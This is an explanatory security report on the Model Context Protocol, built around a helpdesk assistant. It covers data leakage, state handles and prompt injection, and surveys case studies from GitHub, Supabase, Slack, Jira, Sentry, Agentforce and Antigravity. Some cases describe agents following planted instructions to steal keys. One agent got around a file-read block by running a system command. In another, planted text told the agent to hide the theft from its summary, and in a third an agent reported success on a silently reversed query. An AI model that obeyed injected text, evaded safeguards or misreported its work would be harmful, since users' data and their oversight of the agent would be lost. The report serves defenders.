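When the host adds a customer record to the context, the record goes to the model provider, unless the model runs on the helpdesk company's own machines. The host may send the record again with each later message in the conversation. MCP has no rules about what the provider does with the record, so the helpdesk company's contract with the provider has to cover retention and staff access.

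*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) notes that most clients also save their chats. A saved chat keeps the record as it was on the day of the conversation. If the customer later asks the company to delete their data, deleting the record from the customer database does not delete that copy. Some hosts also have a memory that carries notes between conversations, so a detail about one customer could appear in an answer about someone else.

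The model's answer is probably the easiest route to overlook. Suppose the customer record includes an internal note that staff suspect fraud. An employee asks the assistant to draft a refund reply, and the draft mentions "the ongoing review of your account". The employee was allowed to read the note, but the customer wasn't. A filter that searches outgoing email for the note's exact wording would miss the paraphrase.

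### State handles

Some text in the context is sensitive because of what it gives access to. Earlier versions of MCP could connect several requests through a session, whose ID was sent in an HTTP header. The 2026-07-28 version removed sessions. To keep state between requests, a server can now create a state handle, an identifier that it returns in a tool result and the model passes back in later calls. For example, when the assistant starts a refund, the helpdesk's server might return a handle for the draft refund, and the assistant would then pass back that handle to add items to the draft and submit it.

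A handle is ordinary text in the conversation, so it goes wherever the conversation goes. Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs, copied text and the prompts of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), and potentially on other users' screens. If the server accepts a handle from anyone who has it, a colleague who receives a copy of the chat could open or change the refund.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a server that uses authorization to verify every request and forbids it from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. The server should store the handle together with the user ID from the verified token and reject the handle if a different user presents it. Handles should also be random, and an expiry date reduces the risk further. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, adds that operators need a way to clean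 up the stored data, since there is no longer a session whose end could trigger deletion.

A server without logins can't tell one user from another, so anyone who has a handle has access for as long as the handle is valid. For these servers, Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 bits of secure randomness and a limited lifetime. The randomness prevents guessing, but once someone has copied a handle from a chat, only the limited lifetime restricts its use.

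*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026), a VentureBeat article, warns that injected instructions could give an attacker a valid handle. The title overstates the problem for servers that check who owns a handle, because a stolen handle is useless there without the victim's token. Session IDs had the same weakness. Alexander notes that the Python kit's session manager accepted an ID without checking that the caller was the user who had created the session.

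Alexander also reports a survey in which a language model classified the code of 1,000 open-source MCP servers. Only 2.5% kept application data under a session ID, so few existing servers need to move such data to handles. The survey didn't measure how many servers check who owns a handle.

### Data sent to other servers

The model can copy details from a resource into a tool call to a different server. To trace a missing parcel, the helpdesk assistant might send a customer's name and address to a courier's server. The courier needs these details, but it may also log them, share them with partners or suffer a breach.

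One defence is to make values less exact before the agent sends them out. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary et al., 2026) studies how well this works over a long exchange, using an agent that sends a patient's measurements to a diagnostic service. Existing tools add fresh random noise to a number each time it is sent. A parameter, ε, sets the strength of the protection. If two possible true values are a distance *d* apart, the probability of any output can differ between them by a factor of at most e^(ε*d*). A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

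The protection weakens each time a blurred value is released. If two services each receive a separately blurred copy of the same blood sugar reading, the combined privacy loss is 2ε, and a service that asks repeatedly can average out the noise. Releasing related values also weakens the protection, because a blurred height and a separately blurred body mass index both contain information about height. For some common medical formulas, the calculated privacy loss from this overlap can be more than 100 times the nominal ε.

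The alternative, RootGuard, adds noise to each original value once and stores the result. It answers every later request with that noisy value or a figure calculated from it, so further requests reveal nothing new.

The researchers tested both methods against an attacker who requests the same values repeatedly, with ε set to 0.1 for each value. With fresh noise each time, the attacker's estimates were off by an average of 21.8% after one request and 6.2% after 16. This 3.5-fold drop in error is close to the fourfold drop that simple averaging would give. With RootGuard, extra requests didn't improve the estimates.

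RootGuard also gave the service more useful data. Across eight medical calculations, the results were off by 7.8%, compared with 20.3% for fresh noise. However, in that comparison RootGuard used the privacy budget of the whole exchange on the original values, so it added less noise to each than in the attack test. Less noise would also make an attacker's first estimate more accurate. The methods ranked in the same order in 21,600 sessions where the model GPT-5.4 nano made the tool calls.

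The study assumes that software has already identified every sensitive value, which is hard to do in practice. The noise the study adds also suits only numbers. A delivery address must be exact, and a written complaint has no numerical value to alter. Still, a helpdesk that adds noise to a figure before sending it out should do so once and reuse the result.

### Sending less and keeping it for less time

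If the server never returns a field, that field can't reach a log, an answer or another server by this route. For example, the assistant may need only the order date, the amount and the payment status to decide on a refund. The developer can offer a resource with just those fields. An employee who needs the customer's full record can open it in the customer database, outside the assistant.

Free text is harder to trim, because the assistant may need a complaint in full to understand it. The server can replace card numbers, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders before it sends the reply. If the host redacts the text instead, a gateway may already have cached the original. Redaction software will miss some details, such as a customer's description of an illness, so the developer still needs to limit which text fields the resource includes.

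Each place that keeps data needs its own time limit. The Python and TypeScript SDKs serve a cached reply for at most 24 hours, even if the server sends a longer `ttlMs`, and a `ttlMs` of 0 is sensible for personal data. These limits apply only to the cache, so the operator has to set separate deletion periods for logs, traces, saved chats and memory.

Separating tasks limits which data can mix. If employees start a new conversation for each customer and the host keeps customer details out of memory, the model won't have the previous customer's complaint in its context when it writes to the next customer. The host can also disconnect servers that a task doesn't need. When the main agent hands work to a subagent, it can pass an order number and a question instead of the whole conversation.

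## How can text in a resource act as an instruction?

Suppose an employee asks the helpdesk assistant whether a customer should get a refund. Before the model can answer, the host assembles the context from several sources:

1. the company's standing instructions, known as the system prompt
2. the employee's question
3. the refund policy, the customer's ticket and the customer's record

The host joins these parts and marks each one with a role, such as system, user or tool. The model receives the result as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that the model processes every token through the same mechanism, with no built-in distinction between instructions to carry out and data to read. A sentence in the ticket can therefore influence the output just as one from the company can.

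Developers train models to give the system prompt more authority than the user and to treat tool results as information rather than instructions. Models often do this, but they learned it from examples, and nothing in the model enforces it.

The assistant also cannot ignore every request in a ticket. If a customer writes "please refund the blue jacket, not the red one", the model needs that sentence to identify the right item, but the employee should still decide whether to issue the refund. An injected instruction can look much like these ordinary requests.

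### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Databases had a similar problem. Suppose a web page asks for an order number, and the program pastes whatever the visitor types into a query written in SQL, the usual language for databases. A visitor can then change what the query does by typing a fragment of SQL, an attack called SQL injection.

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The program gives the database a query with a blank where the order number belongs, and passes the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the structure of the query first and treats the text only as a value. If the visitor types SQL, the database searches for an order whose number matches that text and finds nothing.

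A language model has no such blank to fill. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. He gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to make a recruiter's AI system approve it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its greater privileges for them.

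### From the first demonstrations to current research

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications the researchers had built. Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and even text the user couldn't see on that page affected the model. The paper compared processing untrusted text to running an untrusted program.

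*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines why role markers fail to prevent this. The researchers trained simple classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained them on the same web text inside each of five role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers.

The researchers then took user messages from real conversations and marked them as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 76–88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool, so the models relied more on the wording than on the marker. A model could therefore treat a request in a ticket as the employee's own because it is phrased like one.

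This confusion also predicted whether an attack would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the command stayed the same but the text around it varied. The attempts that registered most strongly as user text succeeded far more often than those that registered least strongly.

The four models were open and had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may distinguish roles better. The markers also had some effect, since the probability of "tool" was higher with the tool marker than with the user marker. David C's statement that models make no distinction between data and instructions is therefore a little too strong, although an outsider's choice of words can override the markers.

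A model may refuse an injected instruction without identifying its source. Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly recognize familiar attacks. If so, a refusal in one test is weak evidence that the model will refuse in the next. For example, a model might refuse a demand for a password file, which looks suspicious in any ticket, but follow an injected request to approve a refund because it looks like ordinary helpdesk work.

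Role markers are even less useful if the host attaches a resource to the user's message, because the resource and the question then share a role. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) tested whether models can tell where a document ends within one message. They asked 20 models to edit a pasted text, added a casual comment on the line after it, and counted how often the comment's meaning ended up in the edited text.

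Every model made this mistake, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. The rate was 19% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding a blank line didn't help, but explicit markers around the pasted text reduced the rates to 2% and 11.7%. The study had no attacker, and the error was the reverse of an injection because the models treated the user's words as part of the document. The results still give hosts a reason to mark where an attached resource begins and ends.

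Markers reduce confusion without creating what *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls a "hard security boundary". Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a mathematical argument for why perfect separation is out of reach in models of the present kind. Imagine an ideal observer who sees part of a model's internal representation and guesses whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is:

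½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 1 if the representations of trusted and untrusted text never overlap, and 0 if they follow the same distribution. With a TV of 0.9, the observer would still be wrong 5% of the time.

Overlap is certain for single tokens, because the model first represents "refund" as the same list of numbers whether a manager or a stranger wrote it. The numbers differ once the model has processed the surrounding words, but the researchers assume that some overlap remains. The role-confusion results make that assumption plausible but don't prove it for every model.

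The proof shows that no finite amount of training can guarantee that a model will make the same decisions whatever form the same content takes. This property is narrower than full protection from injection, because a model could have it and still obey a plainly worded instruction in a ticket. The proof doesn't apply if a separate program outside the model decides which actions to allow.

### Who can write the text that the model reads?

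To inject an instruction through a resource, an attacker must control some text that reaches the model. The obvious place is the body of a file, but a host may also pass names, descriptions and error messages to the model.

| Text | Helpdesk example | Who can write it | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | A customer's attachment | Anyone who can upload or edit the file | The host adds the file to the context |
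| File name | The attachment's name | Whoever named the file | The host or a tool lists the files |
| Free text in a record | A delivery note on a customer's profile | The customer and staff | The host adds the record |
| Third-party API response | A courier's tracking update | The courier, and anyone whose text it repeats | The server passes on the response |
| Schema names and comments | A comment on a database column | Engineers, and software that creates tables | The model prepares a query |
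| Resource name or description | "Refund for order 4471" | The server's developer, or the author of text that the server copies | The host lists resources for the model |
| Error message | "Unknown product", followed by the customer's entry | The server, and anyone whose text the error repeats | A read or tool call fails |

A person who checks a file may not see everything the model receives. Documents can contain comments, metadata and invisible text that an ordinary viewer doesn't show but a server extracts. The helpdesk's developers should therefore review the text the server returns rather than the page on an employee's screen.

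Fields with a strict format leave less room for instructions. If the server accepts only a number for the order total and one of five fixed words for the order status, a stranger can't put a sentence in either field. A delivery note has to accept sentences, so a stranger could still put instructions there.

Resource descriptions can reach the model before anyone opens the resource. The Model Context Protocol's C# SDK documentation says clients can use a description as a hint to improve the model's understanding of what is available. A developer usually writes these descriptions, but a server could generate them from its data. If the helpdesk's server uses each ticket's subject line as the resource's title, a host that shows the model a list of tickets gives it text written by strangers before anyone opens a ticket.

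A server's error messages can repeat text from other sources, even though they appear to be the server's own. In the Model Context Protocol specification's example of a missing resource, the error includes the URI that the client requested. Agents tend to act on error messages because they need the details to correct mistakes. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, tested an agent that writes a program, runs it and rewrites it after an error. An instruction in a database error led the agent to create an unauthorized administrator account before it carried out the user's request. The researchers consider this attack specific to agents that rewrite code in response to errors.

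Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, give defenders a vocabulary for these risks, with 38 categories of threat to MCP systems. Two of them cover most poisoned resources:

- MCP-12, resource content poisoning, covers hidden instructions in content that a server returns when an agent reads a resource.
- MCP-20, indirect prompt injection via data, covers instructions in outside data that MCP tools bring in.

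MCP-12 and MCP-20 overlap heavily, and both include documents, database records and API responses among their examples. The same malicious ticket could fall under MCP-12 if the host attached it and MCP-20 if a search tool returned it. A team that keeps a risk register would do better to treat the two as a single problem that can arise either way.

MCP-10 and MCP-11 cover instructions in tool descriptions and in the schemas that define a tool's inputs. None of the 38 categories specifically covers the name or description of a resource, so a team working through the list could miss instructions placed there.

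### A trusted server can deliver a stranger's text

Suppose a stranger emails the support address with an instruction meant for the assistant, and the ticket server stores the message. When an employee opens the case, the client connects to the company's genuine server, which confirms that the employee may read the ticket and returns the message unchanged. The stranger's instruction is now in the model's context, even though every security check worked correctly.

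A server can also be malicious, meaning that the person who runs it, or someone who has taken it over, wants to deceive the host. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who publish deceptive servers, attackers who imitate trusted ones, and tampered updates that change what a tool does. Such an attacker can put instructions in any text the server sends.

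A malicious server can also do harm by returning false data, without injecting any instruction. In another of Felendler and colleagues' tests, an agent had to list the doors that one person could open. The server returned a different person's passkey, and the agent used it in a correctly written query that listed the wrong person's doors.

Checks on the server mostly address dishonest servers:

| Check | Malicious server | Honest server with poisoned content |
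|---|---|---|
| Verify the server's identity | Catches impostors, but not a dishonest operator | No effect |
| Review the server's code | May reveal hidden instructions or dishonest behaviour | Little effect, because the instruction is in the data |
| Compare tool definitions with approved copies | Detects later changes to the definitions | No effect |
| Limit who can write to the resource | No effect, because the operator can return any text | Reduces the number of possible attackers |

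Shen and colleagues make a similar distinction, recommending cryptographic controls, such as signatures, against false identities, and isolation within the host against instructions in data. They also suggest verifying resources with hashes, short codes that change if the content changes. A hash lets the host confirm that it has the version of the refund policy that managers approved, but a matching hash for a ticket proves only that the stranger's words arrived unaltered.

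A server can deliver an instruction without having any dangerous tools itself, because the model can use another server's tools, such as the helpdesk's email tool. Gaire and colleagues call this "Cross-Primitive Escalation", in which read-only access leads to an action that changes something. A reviewer who approves each server separately could miss the risk of combining them.

### Content can change after someone reviews it

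A URI identifies a resource, not a particular version of it, so a review covers only the text present at the time. The text can later change without an attack on the server, because serving content that changes is a normal use of resources.

When a resource changes, a subscribed host receives a notice containing the URI but not the new text or a description of the change. To see what changed, the host has to compare the new version with an earlier copy. The server supplies the optional `lastModified` date, so it is useful for sorting but is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

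Templates make advance review harder. A developer who approves `tickets://inbox/{id}` today can't review the tickets it will return next month, because they haven't been written yet. Approving a courier's API or a supplier's web page has the same problem, because another company controls the content and can change it at any time.

Category MCP-16 in *MCP-38* covers "rug pulls", in which a server changes its behaviour after passing a review. Shen and colleagues recommend that clients store hashes of approved tool definitions and ask for approval again if a definition changes. This is practical for tool definitions, which should change rarely, but if clients applied the same check to a resource such as a busy inbox, employees would have to approve every new message.

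For documents that should stay stable, the host can save the reviewed copy and give the model that copy until someone approves a new version. The helpdesk could do this with its refund policy but not with incoming tickets, so it has to assume that any ticket may contain an instruction.

### An injection can change an answer without stealing anything

Felendler and colleagues also showed how text in a schema file could reverse the meaning of a database query. Their test database recorded who could open which doors, and the user asked for everyone with access to door C. An instruction in the schema file's description led the agent to reverse its query's condition, so it searched for access to doors other than C. The agent returned the results and reported that it had completed the task.

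The query was valid, and the agent had permission to run it. No data left the system, so a monitor that watched only for stolen data would have detected nothing. If the same thing happened in the helpdesk, an employee who asked for customers still owed a refund could receive a list of customers who weren't owed one, and might pay the wrong people.

The researchers report that the attack worked both on agents that call tools one at a time and on agents that write programs. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models, and published no success rate. The agent read the file while looking for tools, not through `resources/read`, and the researchers controlled the part of the server that supplied the file. The test shows that schema text can alter a query, but not how often this would happen with a current model and an ordinary MCP resource.

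An attacker with full control of the server could have returned false results directly, so injection through a schema matters more when an outsider can change a description but not the database. To catch such an error, the employee needs to see the query's condition in plain words, such as "doors other than C", next to the results.

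## How has injected content led to stolen data?

An instruction hidden in a ticket can't expose a customer's record unless the assistant can read the record and has some way to send it out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave this dangerous combination its name. Simon Willison is a programmer and one of the people who coined the term "prompt injection". His trifecta consists of:

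- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data to the attacker

The helpdesk assistant has all three, because it reads customer records, reads tickets from strangers and sends email. Without the tickets, a stranger would have no easy way to reach the model. If the assistant couldn't read customer records or couldn't send email, an injected instruction could still mislead it, but the stranger would not receive a customer's record.

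Each part is also a feature that people want. The danger comes from combining them, which MCP makes easy because users can connect servers from many sources to one host. Willison notes that AI vendors promptly fixed almost all the earlier flaws that researchers had used to demonstrate data theft in their products, usually by blocking the way the data got out. A vendor can't do that for a user who has combined the three parts using other companies' servers.

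The trifecta is a test for data theft only. An injected instruction can do other damage even when no private data is involved. *mcp-security-workshop* (sammorrowdrums, 2026), a catalogue of MCP security cases, lists a June 2025 demonstration in which text in a web application led an agent to transfer ownership of the application to the attacker.

Researchers have demonstrated theft through MCP servers, or shown that it was possible, in at least five well-documented cases:

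| Case | Who could write the text | What the agent could read | How data could leave | How the text arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, May 2025 | Anyone on GitHub | The user's private code repositories | A public pull request | Tool result |
| Supabase, 2025 | Any customer who files a ticket | Every table in the database | A reply in the ticket | Tool result |
| Slack, 2025 | The author of a file or document | Local files and Slack messages | A link preview | A file or document from outside the Slack server |
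| Jira, August 2025 | Anyone who can email customer support | A code repository and any keys in it | A web request | Tool result |
| Sentry, June 2026 | Anyone who copies a public key from a website | Keys and code on a developer's machine | A program that the agent runs | Tool result |

### One server can supply all three parts

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), from the Zurich security company Invariant Labs, describes what happened when the company's researchers put an instruction in such an issue.

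The researchers set up an account with a public repository and several private ones. Acting as the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent Anthropic model, to look at the open issues. The model read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

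The agent used the owner's access token, which covered both the public issue and the private files, so the attack worked without anyone tampering with GitHub's server. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server. It recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need and limiting each session to one repository. It also recommended its own security products, so it had a commercial interest in the finding, but it published the full record of the agent's steps, which others can check.

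In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. GitHub presented this partly as a defence against prompt injection and made it free for all users. The defence is only partial because the scan looks for credentials, so it would probably have missed the salary and moving plans in Invariant's demonstration.

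Supabase provides databases to software developers, and its MCP server lets an agent query them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security firm General Analysis. In it, a company keeps its support tickets in the same database as its private data. A customer files a ticket containing an instruction to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. When a developer asks the agent in Cursor to list recent tickets, the agent follows the instruction. The customer then opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

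This agent could leak data without an email tool or web access because the attacker could see one of the fields the agent could write to. A reviewer looking for outgoing channels might easily overlook a ticket reply, since the data stays in the company's database until the customer reads it.

Supabase and its critics disagreed about whether the agent had bypassed the database's row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user may see. Willison reported that the agent used a privileged account to which those rules don't apply. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that the rules "remain fully enforced", but acknowledged that the server had operated with higher privileges in this case. Both descriptions are accurate, but restricting the customer didn't protect the data, because the agent was exempt from the rules and read the data on the customer's behalf.

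Supabase also stated that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. It had already tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, so Supabase told developers never to connect agents directly to production data (the live data of real customers). This advice is sound, but some of Supabase's own users will find it hard to follow because, as Supabase noted in the same reply, many people who build software with AI work alone and have no separate test database.

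Supabase recommends turning on its server's read-only mode, which runs queries through a database account that can't change anything and disables the server's other tools for making changes. In the General Analysis scenario, this mode would stop the agent from writing the stolen tokens into the ticket. The agent could still read them, though, and a second server connected to the same host might provide another way to send them out.

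### Link previews can carry data out

Slack is a workplace chat service. Anthropic published a Slack server as one of its reference examples when it introduced MCP. An operator can configure that server to post only in a single private channel. Letting an agent post there unsupervised looks safe, because only colleagues can read its messages.

*Security Advisory*, from Embrace The Red, a blog that reports security flaws in AI products, explains why this was wrong. When someone posts a link, Slack automatically contacts the linked site to build a preview. If an agent posts a link with a customer's name in the address, Slack passes that name to whoever runs the site, even if no one clicks the link. Anthropic's server didn't turn these previews off.

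The advisory describes two demonstrations. In one, Claude Code analysed a source file that contained an instruction in characters invisible to a human reader, and a key from the developer's settings file reached an outside server. In the other, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Desktop app to summarize a document and post the summary for the team. An instruction in the document made the agent copy a message from one Slack channel into a link and post the link in another. Both channels belonged to the same company, but the request to preview the link went outside it.

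Adding two settings to the server's posting functions would fix the problem by turning off link and media previews, but Anthropic never added them. Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the server two days later. It is unclear from the advisory whether the report led to the archiving. Anthropic had already stopped maintaining many of its reference servers, and it agreed to public disclosure.

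The server still had more than 14,000 downloads a week. According to the blog, Anthropic would probably not issue a CVE, the standard catalogue number for a security flaw. A company that checks its software only against the CVE list could therefore keep running the server without a warning. Anyone who still uses it has to make the change themselves or move to a maintained server.

The same weakness exists wherever software fetches a link or an image automatically. In September 2025, Willison described a flaw that Noma Security had found in Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product. Noma put an instruction in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent followed the instruction and included an image in its answer, and the request for that image sent customers' email addresses to Noma's server.

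Salesforce had a list of sites from which images could load, but it included a domain whose registration had expired, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce then corrected the list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted sites. The Agentforce flaw did not involve MCP, but it shows that a list of approved sites needs maintenance.

### Agents that can run commands

A coding agent can often run programs on the developer's machine, and those programs can normally read files and connect to the internet. An operator who checks only the list of connected MCP servers may therefore miss two parts of the trifecta.

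In August 2025, the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack through Jira, which software teams use to track tasks. Willison explains that companies often connect Jira to their customer support inbox, so that customer emails automatically become tickets. A stranger without a Jira account can then write text that a developer's agent will read. In the demonstration, a developer asked Cursor to work on such a ticket. The agent searched the code repository for a login token and sent it to an outside website, at least some of the time.

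The planted text disguised what the agent was looking for, because models often refuse explicit requests to steal keys. It also instructed the agent to leave the details out of its summary, so the developer might have read a plausible report about a minor fault and closed the ticket.

Cursor replied that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only servers that access trusted content. This advice isn't practical for many users, because a support inbox exists to receive messages from people the company doesn't know, and an agent can do little with a bug tracker if it can't read the bug reports.

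Websites that use Sentry's monitoring software include a public key so that visitors' browsers can report errors, and anyone can use that key to submit a report. In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) disclosed an attack that exploits this, which the company calls "agentjacking". Tenet's researchers submitted fake error reports that included a command presented as Sentry's own advice for resolving the problem. When a developer asked an agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetched the fake report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command.

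The command ran with the developer's permissions, so a malicious version could have taken cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet used a harmless package of its own, and that AI assistants at more than 100 organizations ran it, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. The GitHub and Supabase researchers had used accounts or scenarios they controlled, while Tenet's tests showed that working developers' agents would run an outsider's code. Tenet did not steal anything in these tests.

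Tenet also found 2,388 organizations with usable public keys. Such a key lets a stranger submit an error report, but it doesn't show that the organization has connected an agent to Sentry. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. That rate comes from Tenet's tests and doesn't measure what share of the exposed organizations would have lost data. Tenet sells security for AI agents and benefits if the problem looks large.

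Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter for one specific string from the researchers' test, so an attacker who used different text would get past it.

Sentry has a point, since error reports have to include outside text and the company can't control what a customer's agent does with it. Sentry could still prevent that text from imitating the layout of its own advice, which would make the deception harder but not impossible. Tenet's Barak Sternberg told TechSpective (2026) that he sees a gap in responsibility. Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent session, and the model's developer doesn't know which software packages that customer normally installs.

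In July 2026, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported that instructions hidden in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could steer coding agents into using a developer's permissions to reach sensitive data.

An agent that can run commands can get around limits on its other tools. In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this in Antigravity, Google's code editor. As Willison recounts, a web page presented as a technical guide told the agent in tiny print to collect cloud credentials from a settings file. Antigravity blocked the agent's file-reading tools, including `read_resource`, from opening that file. The agent then read it with an ordinary system command, which the block didn't cover.

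Antigravity also restricted its browser to approved sites, but the default list included a service that lets anyone record incoming requests, so the credentials could still leak. Google listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue it was working to fix. It is safer for defenders to restrict the data itself, for instance by keeping live credentials off the machine, because restricting one tool may leave another route open.

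### What would change if the text came from a resource?

None of the five cases in the table relied on `resources/read`. In four of them, the agent received the planted text as a tool result. In the Slack demonstrations, the text was in a source file or a document, and the data leaked through Anthropic's Slack server.

According to sammorrowdrums, the security company CyberArk showed in July 2025 that an injected instruction could reach the model through a resource's contents or metadata, as well as through tool results, error messages and log messages. A host that checks only tool results would therefore miss instructions that arrive by the other routes.

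The later stages of these attacks would change very little if the injected content arrived through a resource. If the company in the Supabase scenario had offered each ticket as a resource and the host had loaded it automatically, the agent could still have used its database tool both to read the private data and to leak it.

Exposing tickets as resources could lower the attacker's chances if a person has to pick each ticket by hand, because the attacker must then wait for someone to choose the planted one. The agents in the GitHub and Sentry cases were asked to go through all the open items, so a planted item only had to be on the list.

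### Demonstrations and real thefts

The published accounts of these cases describe researchers' work, and none reports that a criminal stole data in the same way. In September 2025, Willison quoted his own remark to The Economist that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to such an attack. The catalogue by sammorrowdrums includes an incident outside the laboratory, involving the postmark-mcp package, but classifies it as a server that changed after users had approved it. That server was itself malicious, unlike those in the GitHub, Supabase and Sentry cases.

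The lack of reported thefts is only modest reassurance, because a company could have suffered one without recognizing it. In all five cases the agent acted with permissions that the user had given it, so logs would record the user's own account reading a file or opening a pull request. Tenet argues that ordinary security products would miss such attacks because they check for unauthorized behaviour. Tenet has an obvious commercial interest in this claim, but the GitHub case supports it, since every request there carried a valid token.

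### How much did user approval help?

In several of these cases, the user could require approval for tool calls, and the results depended on whether they kept that requirement on. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers believed developers could avoid the GitHub attack by checking the agent's actions carefully, but suspected that many users choose "always allow" and stop checking.

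Supabase likewise recommends manual approval but warns that users will tire of it. An attacker can try to tire them faster. sammorrowdrums describes research by the security company Palo Alto Networks on malicious servers that send repeated consent requests until the user grants permanent permission.

Even an attentive user would have needed different knowledge in each case:

| Case | What the user would have been asked to approve | What the user would have had to notice |
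|---|---|---|
| GitHub | A pull request in the user's own repository | Private details in its text |
| Supabase | A database query that adds a message to a ticket | Access tokens in the message |
| Slack | A message to a private channel | That Slack would contact the linked site |
| Jira | A request to a website | A login token in the address |
| Sentry | A command that looked like part of a repair | That a stranger had supplied the command |

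If the host displayed the full text of the GitHub and Supabase requests, a careful user could have seen the evidence and stopped both. The Slack message is harder to judge because the user would have to know how Slack builds previews, and a private channel seems like the safest place to post.

Approval offers the least protection in the Sentry case. In the attack Tenet describes, the developer only had to make the usual request to investigate errors, and Tenet emphasizes that the developer had authorized every step. A developer who saw a confirmation prompt might well have accepted it, since the command appeared to come from the error-monitoring service and the developer had just asked for a fix. To refuse, the developer would have needed to know that the command came from the error report, which anyone could have written.

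## How often do these attacks work?

Three figures are easy to confuse: the share of servers with functions an attacker could use, the share of tests in which a model follows injected text, and the share of real users who are harmed. Finding risky tools on a quarter of servers doesn't mean that a quarter of attacks succeed. Even if a model follows half the injected instructions in laboratory tests, the share of users harmed also depends on how often attackers target them.

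### How many servers have risky functions?

In *Mind Your Server*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,360 public servers offering 12,230 tools. They looked for three functions that match Willison's lethal trifecta: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. A language model used the tools' descriptions to sort them by function. The researchers checked its decisions by hand and then ran the tools in Cursor to confirm that they worked as described.

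Of the tools, 1,062 (8.7%) had at least one of these three functions, as did 370 of the servers (27.2%). Only two servers had all three, so almost all of the 370 could supply only part of an attack. Offering an ordinary web search is enough for a server to be counted.

Five servers picked at random from the census would have about a 4% chance of covering all three functions between them, and ten would have about a 21% chance. The real chance is probably higher, because people choose servers that work well together, and many hosts can read files or open web pages without a server. In the census, 37% of email and messaging servers could send data out, and 29% of software development servers could read private data. A developer who connects one of each and uses the host to browse the web may well have all three functions.

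The census covered only servers that a user can install with a single command, so it left out servers that run only remotely. It also counted tools and not resources.

In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (September 2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues examined how outside text gets in through 177 tools from 20 popular servers, including those for GitHub, Slack and Sentry. Their program reads only each tool's name, description and input format. A language model then uses these to infer where the tool's data probably comes from and whether an outsider could write it.

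The program flagged 143 tools. The researchers confirmed in controlled tests that 95 of the 177 tools were vulnerable. The program had flagged 94 of those, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. A simpler agent using the same model found 81. It tended to treat routine operations such as merging a pull request as safe, even though the reply can include a title that a stranger wrote.

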